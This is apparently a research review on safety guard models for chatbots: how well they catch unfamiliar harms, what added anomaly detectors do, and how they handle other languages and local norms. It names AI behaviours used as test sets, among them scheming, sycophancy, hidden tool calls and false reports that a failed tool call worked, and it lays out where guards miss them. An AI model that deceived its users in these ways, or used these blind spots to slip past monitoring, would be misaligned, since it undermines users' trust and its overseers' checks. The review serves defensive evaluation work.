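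Larger guards did better on average, but not on the hardest failures. Average recall on the held-out sets rose from 21.4% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma guard to 32.9% for the 27-billion-parameter one. Recall on insecure code was 0.0% for all six guards in the study, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and recall on missing tools stayed below 1%.

### Comparison with a model that had no safety training

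These results show a large generalisation gap, but they do not show erosion. The general model in the table is the closest substitute for a base model, because a pretrained model cannot readily give verdicts. Feng and colleagues trained it from the same pretrained Gemma on ordinary instruction-following examples, then asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how well each conversation followed a written set of principles.

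The general model's recall averaged 18.2% over all eight sets and 13.6% over the held-out ones, less than half the guard's. By this measure, safety training also improved recognition of most harms it did not cover.

The threshold may explain part of the difference. The general model occasionally gave safe conversations very low ratings, so keeping false alarms to 1% required a very strict threshold. Suppose it gave the lowest rating, 0, to 2% of safe conversations and 90% of harmful ones. Flagging every conversation rated 0 would break the 1% limit, so the only permitted threshold would flag nothing. Recall would be zero even though the ratings separated most harmful conversations from safe ones. Something like this probably happened with the other five pretrained models, whose general versions had a recall of 0.0% on every test set, including familiar harms.

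Results at other thresholds also suggest the comparison is fragile. Feng and colleagues also asked the general model to rate its own uncertainty. Average recall using this score was 0% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 10.3% at 1% and 28.4% at 2%. The guard's recall rose much less, from 33.7% to 38.8% to 44.1%. ROC-AUC would show how much of the remaining difference comes from ranking, but the paper does not report it.

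Hidden tool calls are the main exception. The general model caught 14.7% of them and the guard only 2.8%, even though the strict threshold put the general model at a disadvantage. Safety training may have eroded some of the guard's ability to detect them. But the general model may also have learned about tools from its instruction-following data, 3.6% of which the search flagged as possible examples of this failure.

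### Adding a detector of unfamiliar text

If a guard cannot recognise a new harm, a system could still detect that the conversation looks unlike anything in the training data. Feng and colleagues tested two detectors of this kind.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is usually defined as

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)).

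A model that gives each token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The researchers trained a model to predict safe conversations, so a high perplexity suggests that a conversation differs from the safe ones it was trained on.

The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard's internal features at the last token of the conversation. It calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features over the safe training conversations, then measures how far a new conversation's features h are from the mean:

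distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If safe conversations average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a conversation at 16 has a distance of 3. With many features, the formula also accounts for correlations between them.

The system adds the detector's score to the guard's:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score.

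The researchers chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harms at a false positive rate of 1%. They used no unfamiliar conversations to set it. When they used both detectors, they put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them.

With both detectors, average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7% over all eight sets, and from 31.3% to 39.2% over the held-out ones. Nearly all the improvement came from the four failures that the guard already caught fairly often. Perplexity is a poor signal for lies about failed calls because it averages over the whole conversation, so one false sentence among many ordinary ones hardly changes it.

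The benefit also depended on the model. With both detectors added, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard performed slightly better than a Qwen guard about twenty times larger. Adding them to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma guard raised recall by less than half a point.

The detectors also flag harmless text that looks unusual. On 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili, the guard alone raised no false alarms, but the false-alarm rate rose to 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance, and 97.8% with both. The threshold still allowed only 1% false alarms on familiar conversations, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

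Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the rate from 98.4% to 7.6% with Mahalanobis distance alone, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Just 20 examples can have a large effect because the original data vary very little in the new direction. Suppose 20 of 50,000 training conversations lie 100 standard deviations from the mean in some direction. They add about (20/50,000) × 100² = 4 to the original variance of 1, which reduces their distance from 100 to about 45.

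This correction works only after someone has identified the harmless material that causes false alarms. It could also make harmful Swahili conversations look less unusual. MOOD contains no such conversations, so it cannot be used to test this.

The Mahalanobis detector provides some indirect evidence against feature distortion. The pretrained model's features gave average recall of at most 40.0% when combined with the guard, compared with 44.8% for the guard's own features. If fine-tuning had erased useful distinctions, the pretrained features should have been better at revealing unfamiliar conversations. The guard's advantage appeared mainly at the last token, which fine-tuning had trained it to use for its verdict. Averaging the features over all tokens gave 39.3% for both models.

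### Does more varied training help?

Feng and colleagues next added some of the held-out failures to the training data and tested guards on the rest. They trained seven guards, each with one added failure, and seven more, each with all the failures except the one used to test it.

Training a guard on one failure can also raise its recall on similar ones. Training on hidden tool calls, for instance, raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. The researchers therefore compared each guard trained on six added failures with the "union" of six guards trained on one each, counting a harm as caught if any of the six flagged it. If the guard trained on all six caught more than the union, variety itself would have helped. The table gives recall in per cent for Gemma 2 9B.

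| Unseen failure | Original guard | Union of six guards | One guard, six added failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Average | 31.3 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

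The single guard did much better than the union on scheming and hidden tool calls, but about the same or worse on most of the others. Across all six pretrained models, it beat the union in 19 of 42 comparisons, including all six on scheming. Feng and colleagues concluded that variety helps with some failures, but not reliably.

The comparison probably understates the benefit. Each guard in the union could wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so the six together could flag up to 6%, while the single guard was limited to 1%.

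The comparison with the original guard matters more to a developer. Adding six other failures to the training data raised average recall on the unseen one by 11 to 21 points, depending on the pretrained model. In every case, this gain was larger than the gain from adding both detectors. Some of the improvement came from overlap between the two kinds of tool deception, but recall on scheming also more than doubled for Gemma 2 9B. Insecure code remained very hard to catch, with recall of at most 10.2%.

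### Leaving out ordinary topics

Guard models do better when the harm left out of training is another topic of ordinary harmful requests. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data of a small guard with 86 million parameters, and compared it with a version trained on all the data. The scores are F1 in per cent.

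| Topic | Trained on the topic | Topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The guard's performance barely fell on three topics left out of its training, but it had trained on related data. For example, the false information topic was not entirely new, because the training data still had a separate category for material harm caused by misinformation.

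The drop for copyright may be larger than it looks. The dataset gives topics only to unsafe prompts, so if each score covers only prompts on that topic, there are no safe prompts to flag wrongly and precision is always 100%. Recall is then F1 / (2 − F1), so recall on copyright fell from about 77% to 45%. Such scores also cannot show whether the guard caught unseen topics by flagging too many prompts in general.

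Familiar harms can be hard to recognise when the request depends on specialist knowledge. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead investors. When the researchers removed all 19,907 financial, medical and legal examples from their guard's training data, F1 on specialist prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%. Part of the fall may reflect unfamiliar wording, because they used much the same process to write the training and test prompts.

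On the chatbot's answers, F1 fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. An answer often spells out a harm that the prompt leaves implicit. The dataset also pairs harmful prompts with both refusals and compliant answers, so the guard could classify many answers correctly just by recognising a refusal.

Ghosh and colleagues tested NVIDIA's guard model on four categories missing from its training policy. F1 was 0.895 for medical advice, 0.875 for legal advice, 0.722 for financial advice and 0.699 for requests for unsuitable images. They then added conversations to the training data in which an assistant had to stay within permitted topics, and F1 rose in all four categories, by between 0.015 and 0.073. These conversations contained rules but not the new harms, so training a guard to apply rules may help it with new categories. The researchers did not report the base model's scores on the four categories,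 so the results don't show whether fine-tuning had eroded its judgement.

### Differences across eight domains

The performance of released guards also varies greatly between domains. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 moderation systems in eight domains, using more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 real policies and regulations. They had language models write examples that broke a particular rule, then rewrite them as safe examples on the same subject.

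The table gives F1 scores in per cent for four versions of Meta's Llama Guard, for IBM's Granite Guardian, and for LLM Guard, which uses the general model GPT-4o.

| Domain | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 | Granite Guardian 3B | LLM Guard (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online communities | 38.4 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| EU data protection law | 16.1 | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
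| Finance | 23.7 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 58.5 | 90.4 | 85.9 |
| Education | 15.2 | 44.7 | 28.6 | 33.5 | 80.0 | 62.9 |
| Code generation | 28.3 | 51.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 | 63.8 | 49.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 61.9 | 88.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 83.9 |

Llama Guard improved steadily on online communities, but versions 3 and 4 scored lower than version 2 in all the other domains in the table. On data protection, recall fell from 60.2% for version 2 to 3.4% for version 4. This looks like the narrowing the erosion hypothesis predicts, but the base model, policy and training data could all differ between versions. A guard may also score badly because its policy has no category for the rule being tested.

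Kang and colleagues found a weaker version of the same trade-off within one domain. On rules from Instagram, average F1 rose from 0.294 for Llama Guard 1 to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 on hate speech, a much more familiar category, fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between versions 3 and 4, but a drop that small could easily have causes other than the broader coverage.

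Guards that haven't been fine-tuned can also perform unevenly across domains. LLM Guard's scores ranged from 49.0% on code generation to 85.9% on finance, while Granite Guardian's ranged from 63.8% to 90.4% over the same domains. Both did worst on code, so code may be harder to judge.

### What separates near harms from far ones?

Feng and colleagues plotted conversations using the internal features of their 32-billion-parameter Qwen guard, along the directions in which the conversations varied most. Familiar conversations fell roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Controlling and sycophantic answers also fell along this line, while tool deception and insecure code lay far from it. If the guard's verdict depends mainly on position along the line, the guard can miss a harm even when its internal features clearly show that the conversation is unusual.

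Distance from the training data doesn't measure harm, however, as the false alarms on Swahili show. That distance also depends on more than the type of harm. Wang and colleagues found large failures on ordinary harmful prompts that merely came from another collection.

MOOD also mixes new harms with new formats. The guard's recall averaged 56.6% on the three sets with familiar prompts and 12.4% on the four with unusual ones. The guard may give low scores to all code and tool conversations, harmful or not, and the benchmark has no sets of secure code or honest tool use to check this. Pairing each insecure program with a secure one would show whether the guard can tell them apart.

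In a small experiment with pairs of this kind, a researcher fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to distinguish insecure from secure code, using examples from the dataset that supplied MOOD's insecure code. The tuned model then compared two chatbots' answers to everyday questions, such as whether deli meat is safe in pregnancy. One chatbot had been trained on insecure code and the other on secure code. The tuned model gave the one trained on insecure code higher scores for misalignment. Neither the untuned Gemma model nor Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger prompted model, could tell the two apart.

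Here, narrow fine-tuning gave the judge a small ability outside its training domain rather than eroding one. On code, the judge picked out the chatbot trained on insecure code in about 66% of pairs overall, similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 64%. But it missed an unsafe way of running user input that its training examples had not included. Adding medical advice to its training made it much worse on the everyday questions, apparently because it learned differences in style between good and bad advice. A new kind of harm was therefore not always closer to what the judge had learned when it came from the same subject as the training data.

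Research on how models produce harmful text suggests why training on one kind of harm might help a guard model recognise another. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, a 2026 paper, identified weights that models use to produce one kind of harmful answer. Removing these weights also greatly reduced most other kinds. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, but the weights for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those for trivia. If models also recognise harms through shared features, a guard could learn about violence from examples of other crimes, but the experiments tested only how models produce harmful answers.

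The sharing is incomplete. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) examined the parts of a model's internal signals that are specific to one category of harm. Adding the signal for hate, harassment and violence, or for adult content, often made a harmless instruction appear harmful to the model. The signals for privacy violations and illegal activity had much smaller effects and seemed to represent mainly the topic. The categories ranked in a similar order in all three models tested, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

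A harmful text can also look ordinary while its meaning is far from the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes changes in background, such as style, from changes in meaning that affect the label. It found that methods based on a text's probability, such as perplexity, work better on changes in background and can miss small changes. A false report that a playlist now exists is one such small change. Each sentence is harmless by itself, so the guard must compare the report with the preceding error message to detect the harm.

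The hardest cases in these experiments often require more than recognising harmful language. Catching tool deception requires comparing two parts of a conversation. Recognising insecure code or financial "haircuts" requires technical knowledge, and judging copyright may require knowing who owns a text. Training on openly harmful chat does little to teach a guard to use such knowledge, even if its base model has it.

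## Do guard models judge well in other languages and cultures?

Guard models trained in many languages generally recognise familiar harms in translation, but guards trained only in English often miss them. In one comparison, an English-only guard did worse than its base model in eight other languages, which is good evidence that fine-tuning eroded its judgement. Guards are much weaker on local norms, such as what people in a particular country find disrespectful. It is less clear that fine-tuning caused this weakness, because few studies test the base model and people often disagree about the correct label.

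### What a translated benchmark leaves out

A translated benchmark can test whether a guard model reads a language without testing whether it knows the local customs. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a guide to Songkran, the new-year festival, that puts the Buddhist bathing ritual at the start. According to *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), this order is right in Myanmar, but in Thailand the ritual comes at the end, which makes the guide inappropriate there. A benchmark that translated the request from Burmese into Thai would keep the label "safe", which would be wrong in Thailand.

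Norms can also differ between places that share a language. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) notes that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, although people speak Mandarin in both. The meanings of words differ too. For example, *xífù* usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" elsewhere.

A guard model may fail on cases from other languages and cultures because fine-tuning removed cultural knowledge or because the base model never had it. Only testing the base model can show which.

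### Familiar harms in translation

*WildGuardTestJP* (Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues) translated the WildGuardTest benchmark into Japanese and tested guard models alongside general models from the same families. The table gives F1 in per cent, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3Guard-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 78.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 87.4 |
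| Harmful answers | 72.3 | 77.1 | 72.1 | 77.7 |
| Refusals | 84.7 | 89.2 | 85.2 | 80.7 |

Both guards beat their general counterparts at recognising harm. The only loss was in gpt-oss-safeguard's recognition of refusals.

WildGuard, whose training data is in English, scored 77.3% on the Japanese prompts. When the researchers translated that training data into Japanese and fine-tuned a Llama model on it, the new guard scored 88.5%. The two guards have different base models, so the language of the training data may not explain the whole difference.

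The gap can be much wider in other languages. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built the RabakBench benchmark from 1,341 examples in Singlish, an English-based creole that mixes in Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They translated the examples into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, keeping the labels, and tested 13 moderation systems. The table gives F1 in per cent for five of the systems.

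| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

Chua and colleagues contrast WildGuard's average of 47.3% with the 86.1% its developers reported on English benchmarks. But WildGuard scored 78.9% on Singlish, so most of the drop came from Malay and Tamil, not local slang. Poor translation is unlikely to explain WildGuard's Tamil score, because Qwen3Guard did better in Tamil than in Singlish.

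These F1 scores are a poor measure of false alarms. Since 76.6% of the examples are unsafe, a system that flagged everything would score about 87%, which is higher than the average score of any of the 13 systems. The researchers also generated about a fifth of the Singlish examples by searching for mistakes in five existing moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3, which lowers the scores of those five in particular.

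The researchers describe one kind of false alarm. Singlish speakers sometimes express frustration by talking about jumping onto the train tracks. The human annotators recognised the expression, but most of the guards treated it as a serious sign of self-harm.

RabakBench's results don't show whether fine-tuning eroded the guard models' judgement, because Chua and colleagues did not test the base models. WildGuard's base model, for example, may have understood Tamil poorly before fine-tuning.

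### An English-only guard and its base model

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, provide the missing comparison. Their team at NVIDIA converted the English Aegis 2.0 dataset into eight more languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. They wanted to adapt the examples to each culture as well as translate them, using the following steps:

1. **Sorting.** A language model separated examples tied to a particular culture from general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house.
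2. **Adapting.** Another model rewrote the cultural examples for each target culture, changing details such as names, festivals, food and idioms. A request for jokes about one religious group, for instance, might become a request for jokes about a group in India.
3. **Relabelling.** Four models voted on whether each rewritten example was safe. The researchers kept it only if the result matched the original label.
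4. **Translating and filtering.** Google Translate produced the final text. The researchers then translated it back into English and discarded it if their older English guard gave the new version a different label from the original. Another model removed poor translations.

Adding jailbreak examples brought the dataset to 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English. The method adds local details to familiar harms, but it cannot teach a guard that the same act is acceptable in one country and offensive in another. The relabelling step would discard the Songkran guide for that reason. Some of the rewriting was superficial, and some examples were left unchanged.

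The team built the new guard by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this data with LoRA. Their older guard has the same base model but was trained only on English data. The general models received the same written policy as the new guard. The table gives average F1 in per cent over the nine languages.

| Model | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the base model) | 77.6 | 78.5 |
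| English-only guard | 63.9 | 79.0 |
| Guard trained on plain translations | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Final multilingual guard | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 84.6 | 83.6 |

On prompts, the English-only guard scored 13.6 points below its base model's overall F1 of 77.6%. The guard scored 86.3% in English but averaged only 61.1% in the other eight languages. The paper's comparison doesn't break down the base model's score by language, but even if the base model had scored 100% in English, it would have needed an average of 74.8% in the other languages to reach its overall score. Training on English alone therefore lowered average F1 on prompts in those languages by at least 13 points.

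Part of this loss may come from a misplaced threshold. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, the English-only guard caught 92% in English, 55% in Chinese and 43% in Arabic. It may still have scored most harmful Arabic prompts higher than safe ones, but Joshi and colleagues did not report ROC-AUC, which would measure this. The guard showed no average loss on answers, although its strong English score could offset a small loss in other languages in that average.

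Whatever the cause, training on translated data prevented the loss. The guard trained on plain translations scored 7 points above the base model on prompts. The erosion therefore came from the narrow choice of language in the training data, not from safety fine-tuning in general.

Adapting the examples to each culture made less difference than translating them. It raised the average F1 across eight tests from 81.7% to 82.8%. The largest gain, 4 points, was on prompts from PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual benchmark. F1 on that benchmark's English prompts rose by almost as much, so knowledge of the other eight cultures probably wasn't the main reason for the gain.

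The researchers also trained versions on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each on 17. Average F1 on prompts was 79.1% with two training languages, 84.3% with four and 85.3% with twelve. The four-language version was trained on English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so it recognised familiar harms well even though 13 of the test languages were not among those four. But those 13 were mostly European, such as Italian, Dutch and Czech, and a guard might do worse in languages with less text available for pretraining.

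The final guard also slightly outscored Llama-3.1-405B, a general model about fifty times larger. Joshi and colleagues point out that general models may use a different definition of "unsafe", while the guard was trained on examples labelled by the same rules as the test. The comparison therefore suggests only that fine-tuning made a small model about as accurate as a very large one under this particular policy.

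### Local norms in Southeast Asia

A team that includes several of the SEA-Guard researchers had earlier built a benchmark that separates language from local norms. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, covered seven Southeast Asian languages, from Burmese to Vietnamese, and paired every item with an English version. The benchmark has three parts:

- **Familiar harms.** Native speakers corrected machine translations of 600 items from English benchmarks.
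- **Local topics with clear intent.** Native speakers wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about the same local subject, such as a festival or a public figure.
- **Subtle norms.** The researchers listed things people should not do in each country and generated requests for content that encourages or explains them. Local annotators then decided whether each request was actually harmful.

The results use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but a classifier that scores items at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe items.

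On familiar harms, the average score for prompts was 5.7 points lower in the regional languages than in English. Scores stayed high on local topics with clear intent, so unfamiliar names and places caused little trouble. Even in English, scores on subtle norms were about 36 points lower than on familiar harms.

That fall overstates how much harder subtle norms are to judge. About 58% of the prompts about familiar harms were unsafe, but only about 22% of those about subtle norms, so a model that scored prompts at random would also lose about 36 points. The results for chatbot answers are more convincing because the unsafe share was similar, at about 42% for familiar harms and 39% for subtle norms, yet average scores still fell by 21 points.

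The benchmark doesn't include any guard alongside its exact base model. The closest pair is Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also differ in instruction tuning. The table gives AUPRC on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | General, English | Guard, English | General, regional | Guard, regional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: familiar harms | 89.8 | 93.9 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Prompts: local topics | 95.1 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 95.7 |
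| Prompts: subtle norms | 60.3 | 56.7 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
| Answers: familiar harms | 84.1 | 92.1 | 71.3 | 86.8 |
| Answers: subtle norms | 63.2 | 67.1 | 45.5 | 64.8 |

The guard outscored the general model everywhere except on prompts about subtle norms, where it trailed by 3.6 points in English and 2.5 in the regional languages. This fits the erosion hypothesis, but the differences are small. In the SEA-Guard paper, the same guard scored 44.1 on the regional-language prompts instead of 47.4. That 3.3-point difference between measurements is larger than the guard's 2.5-point deficit in those languages.

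Other general models also did well on these prompts. Gemma-3-4B scored 59.5 in English, higher than every fine-tuned guard in the comparison. But the annotators also required a text to suit the country's traditions and regulations, so the guards might have scored low because they apply a different policy rather than because they lost knowledge.

The researchers then told three general models to consider the norms of the country concerned. This raised the score of Gemma-SEA-LION, a 27-billion-parameter model trained extensively on Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points on the regional prompts. Without the instruction, it had scored no better than the ordinary Gemma model of the same size. The same instruction lowered the scores of Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o by 2.7 and 1.5 points. A model may therefore have useful cultural knowledge but not apply it until asked, while an instruction cannot supply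 knowledge that a model lacks.

### Implicit hate speech in Bangla

A classifier can process a language well and still misinterpret what people mean. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) trained six hate-speech detectors on about 75,000 Bangla posts, and also on a combined set of about 120,000. It then tested the detectors on about 200 newly labelled posts from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

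The detectors included BanglaBERT, a small language model pretrained on Bangla text. Its F1 was 91.4% on the benchmarks and 75.3% on the new posts. It was 63.4% on implicit hate, which people express through sarcasm or emojis rather than openly hostile words. The accuracy of a simpler neural network fell from 78.0% to 51.2%.

Emojis caused some of the difficulty. Accounting for their meaning improved detection of implicit hate by up to 12%, while removing them lowered F1 from 0.75 to 0.63. The detectors also often misclassified political and satirical comments, so relying on them could suppress legitimate speech.

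The new test set is small, and only some of its posts are implicit hate, so the exact figures are uncertain. The study also cannot show erosion, because BanglaBERT cannot classify posts until it is fine-tuned, so there was no earlier judgement to compare against. Its training data may simply have contained too little implicit hate.

### How much do people agree?

If people disagree about what is harmful, no classifier can match all of them. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

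kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people each call half the items unsafe, they will agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

Seven raters labelled 200 of Kavumba and colleagues' Japanese translations. Agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.60 for prompts and 0.54 for answers, similar to the 0.50 and 0.55 reported for the English original. Much of the disagreement therefore exists before translation. The Japanese labels matched the English ones on only 79.5% of prompts. Guards in the Japanese test are scored against the English labels, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that Japanese speakers would agree with the guard.

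RabakBench took its final labels from a majority vote of three language models. Chua and colleagues had first compared the models with six human annotators on 50 Singlish examples. Kappa between each model and the annotators' consensus ranged from 0.68 to 0.72. This agreement is fairly high, but comparing the models with a consensus hides disagreement among the annotators.

Tasawong and colleagues found that annotators disagreed more about cultural content than about general harms. For example, some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe, while others did not. Four people labelled each item about subtle norms, and any item without a clear majority was labelled "sensitive". Annotators could also choose that label themselves, and 52% of the prompts received it.

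The researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe because a chatbot can still answer them carefully, but counted sensitive answers as harmful. Counting sensitive prompts as harmful too would have raised the unsafe share of prompts from 22% to 75%. So for about half of the prompts, the "correct" verdict depends on this labelling choice rather than on agreement among local people.

The three guards that the researchers examined usually gave sensitive items confident scores, rating them as clearly safe or clearly harmful rather than uncertain.

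None of these benchmarks had people from several countries label the same text, which would directly measure how much norms differ between countries. RabakBench's translations kept the labels of the Singlish originals, and the annotators for subtle norms in Southeast Asia each labelled items about their own country. The disagreement figures above therefore mostly reflect disagreement between people in the same country, and disagreement between countries could be greater.

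### A guard tuned for Taiwan

If a guard lacks local knowledge, further fine-tuning may supply it. Chu and colleagues at Chunghwa Telecom tested this by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 8B to make TWGuard. Their dataset has 18,134 Taiwanese prompts, mainly from chatbot conversations and the gossip board of PTT, a popular online forum. Of these, 1,302 were unsafe. People found and labelled 669 of them in the original sources. A language model without the usual safety restrictions produced the other 633 by rewriting safe prompts to make them harmful, and annotators checked the results.

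The researchers trained for about one pass over 16,267 prompts, using a single graphics processor. They tested both guards on 665 other prompts, 133 of them unsafe.

| | Llama Guard 3 8B | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts missed | 58 of 133 | 8 of 133 |
| Safe prompts flagged | 14 of 532 | 1 of 532 |
| Recall | 56.4% | 94.0% |
| False positive rate | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| AUPRC (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 97.0 |

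Misses and false alarms both fell, so a new threshold alone cannot explain the improvement. About 69% of the original guard's misses used a style of question, common in Taiwanese internet slang, that looks like idle curiosity but often carries an insult. Others used Hokkien words written in Chinese characters.

The comparison with Qwen3Guard shows that norms matter even when a guard has trained on plenty of Mandarin. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. The annotators regarded this as ordinary civic discussion.

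TWGuard's scores may be too high, however, because the test prompts came from the same pool as the training data. The safe examples had low toxicity ratings from automated tools, so they may have been easy to recognise. The team also dropped 420 of the 2,009 forum posts selected for annotation because annotators were unsure or the posts fell outside their criteria. If the safe examples included few gossip-style questions, TWGuard could also have learned to treat that style as a sign of harm. Testing it on harmless gossip-style questions would show whether it had.

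A version trained on only 1,078 examples still had a recall of 97.7% and a false positive rate of 1.7%. Learning from so few examples suggests that the model already understood much of the slang and mainly had to learn which uses were harmful. However, it would also get these results if it had learned an easy shortcut.

Chu and colleagues tested TWGuard on ToxicChat to check whether it had kept its original abilities. Its F1 was 0.645, while the Qwen Team had reported 0.538 for Llama Guard 3. This is encouraging, but it is only one benchmark, and different teams measured the two scores. ToxicChat and TWGuard's training data also have a similar share of unsafe prompts, about 7%, so the gain may partly reflect a threshold better suited to that share. Chu and colleagues did not test whether TWGuard had become worse in other languages or on harms that are rare in both datasets.

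### Guards tuned for Southeast Asia

SEA-Guard is a larger attempt at local tuning. Tasawong and colleagues generated about 870,000 training examples per language on 53 topics, such as food, religion and elections. They had a language model score each example ten times on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), then averaged the scores. Examples with an average between 0.33 and 0.66 were labelled "sensitive". They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label confidently, since the guard might learn shortcuts from them. Native speakers checked a sample and judged 8% of it to be poor in both writing and labelling.

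The table compares the 12-billion-parameter SEA-Guard with Qwen3Guard 8B and two general models on subtle norms in the regional languages. The scores are AUPRC, and those for the general models come from the earlier benchmark paper.

| Model | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 47.6 | 71.1 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 61.7 | 73.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.3 | 63.9 |

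SEA-Guard clearly beat Qwen3Guard on prompts. SEA-Guard's base model, Gemma-3-12B, is not in either comparison, but the scores of a smaller and a larger Gemma model suggest roughly how it would have done. On answers, SEA-Guard scored well above both, so local tuning probably helped. On prompts, it scored between them, so the base model might already have done about as well.

SEA-Guard scored higher than Gemma-3-12B on all seven measures in English tests that combine images and text, by 1.4 to 8.4 points, although it had trained only on text. It also did well on general text benchmarks, averaging 96.3 on prompts and 92.5 on answers, compared with 94.7 and 93.1 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Training on local examples therefore did not leave it weak on ordinary harms, although the base model's scores on these text benchmarks are missing.

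Tuning a classifier for one country doesn't necessarily help in neighbouring countries. LionGuard 2, a small classifier designed for Singapore, scored 72.7 on familiar harms in the seven regional languages, while Llama Guard 3 8B scored 90.4. Most of those languages are outside LionGuard 2's intended use.

In preliminary experiments with SEA-Guard, adding general safety data to the training set improved scores on general benchmarks but lowered them on cultural ones. The researchers did not publish figures for this trade-off. They left the general data out because cultural safety was their main aim.

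## Does the way a guard model is trained, or trained again, change the loss?

The training method affects how well a guard model performs on unfamiliar data, but the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning seems to matter less than the training data and what the model learns to write. Small models that learned to give a reason after their verdict improved more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. In another study, a guard that reasoned before its verdict missed almost all the harmful answers from two unfamiliar sources when false alarms had to be rare. Further training on data unrelated to safety can make a finished guard unusable, but one guard kept nearly all of its earlier performance after further training on safety examples.

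### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so one might expect it to distort features less than full fine-tuning does, much as reinforcement learning mostly did less harm than supervised learning on image policies. Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on a matched pair of small Ettin models, an encoder and a decoder, each with about 400 million parameters and the same pretraining data. The encoder reads the whole prompt at once, while the decoder reads from left to right and can write text.

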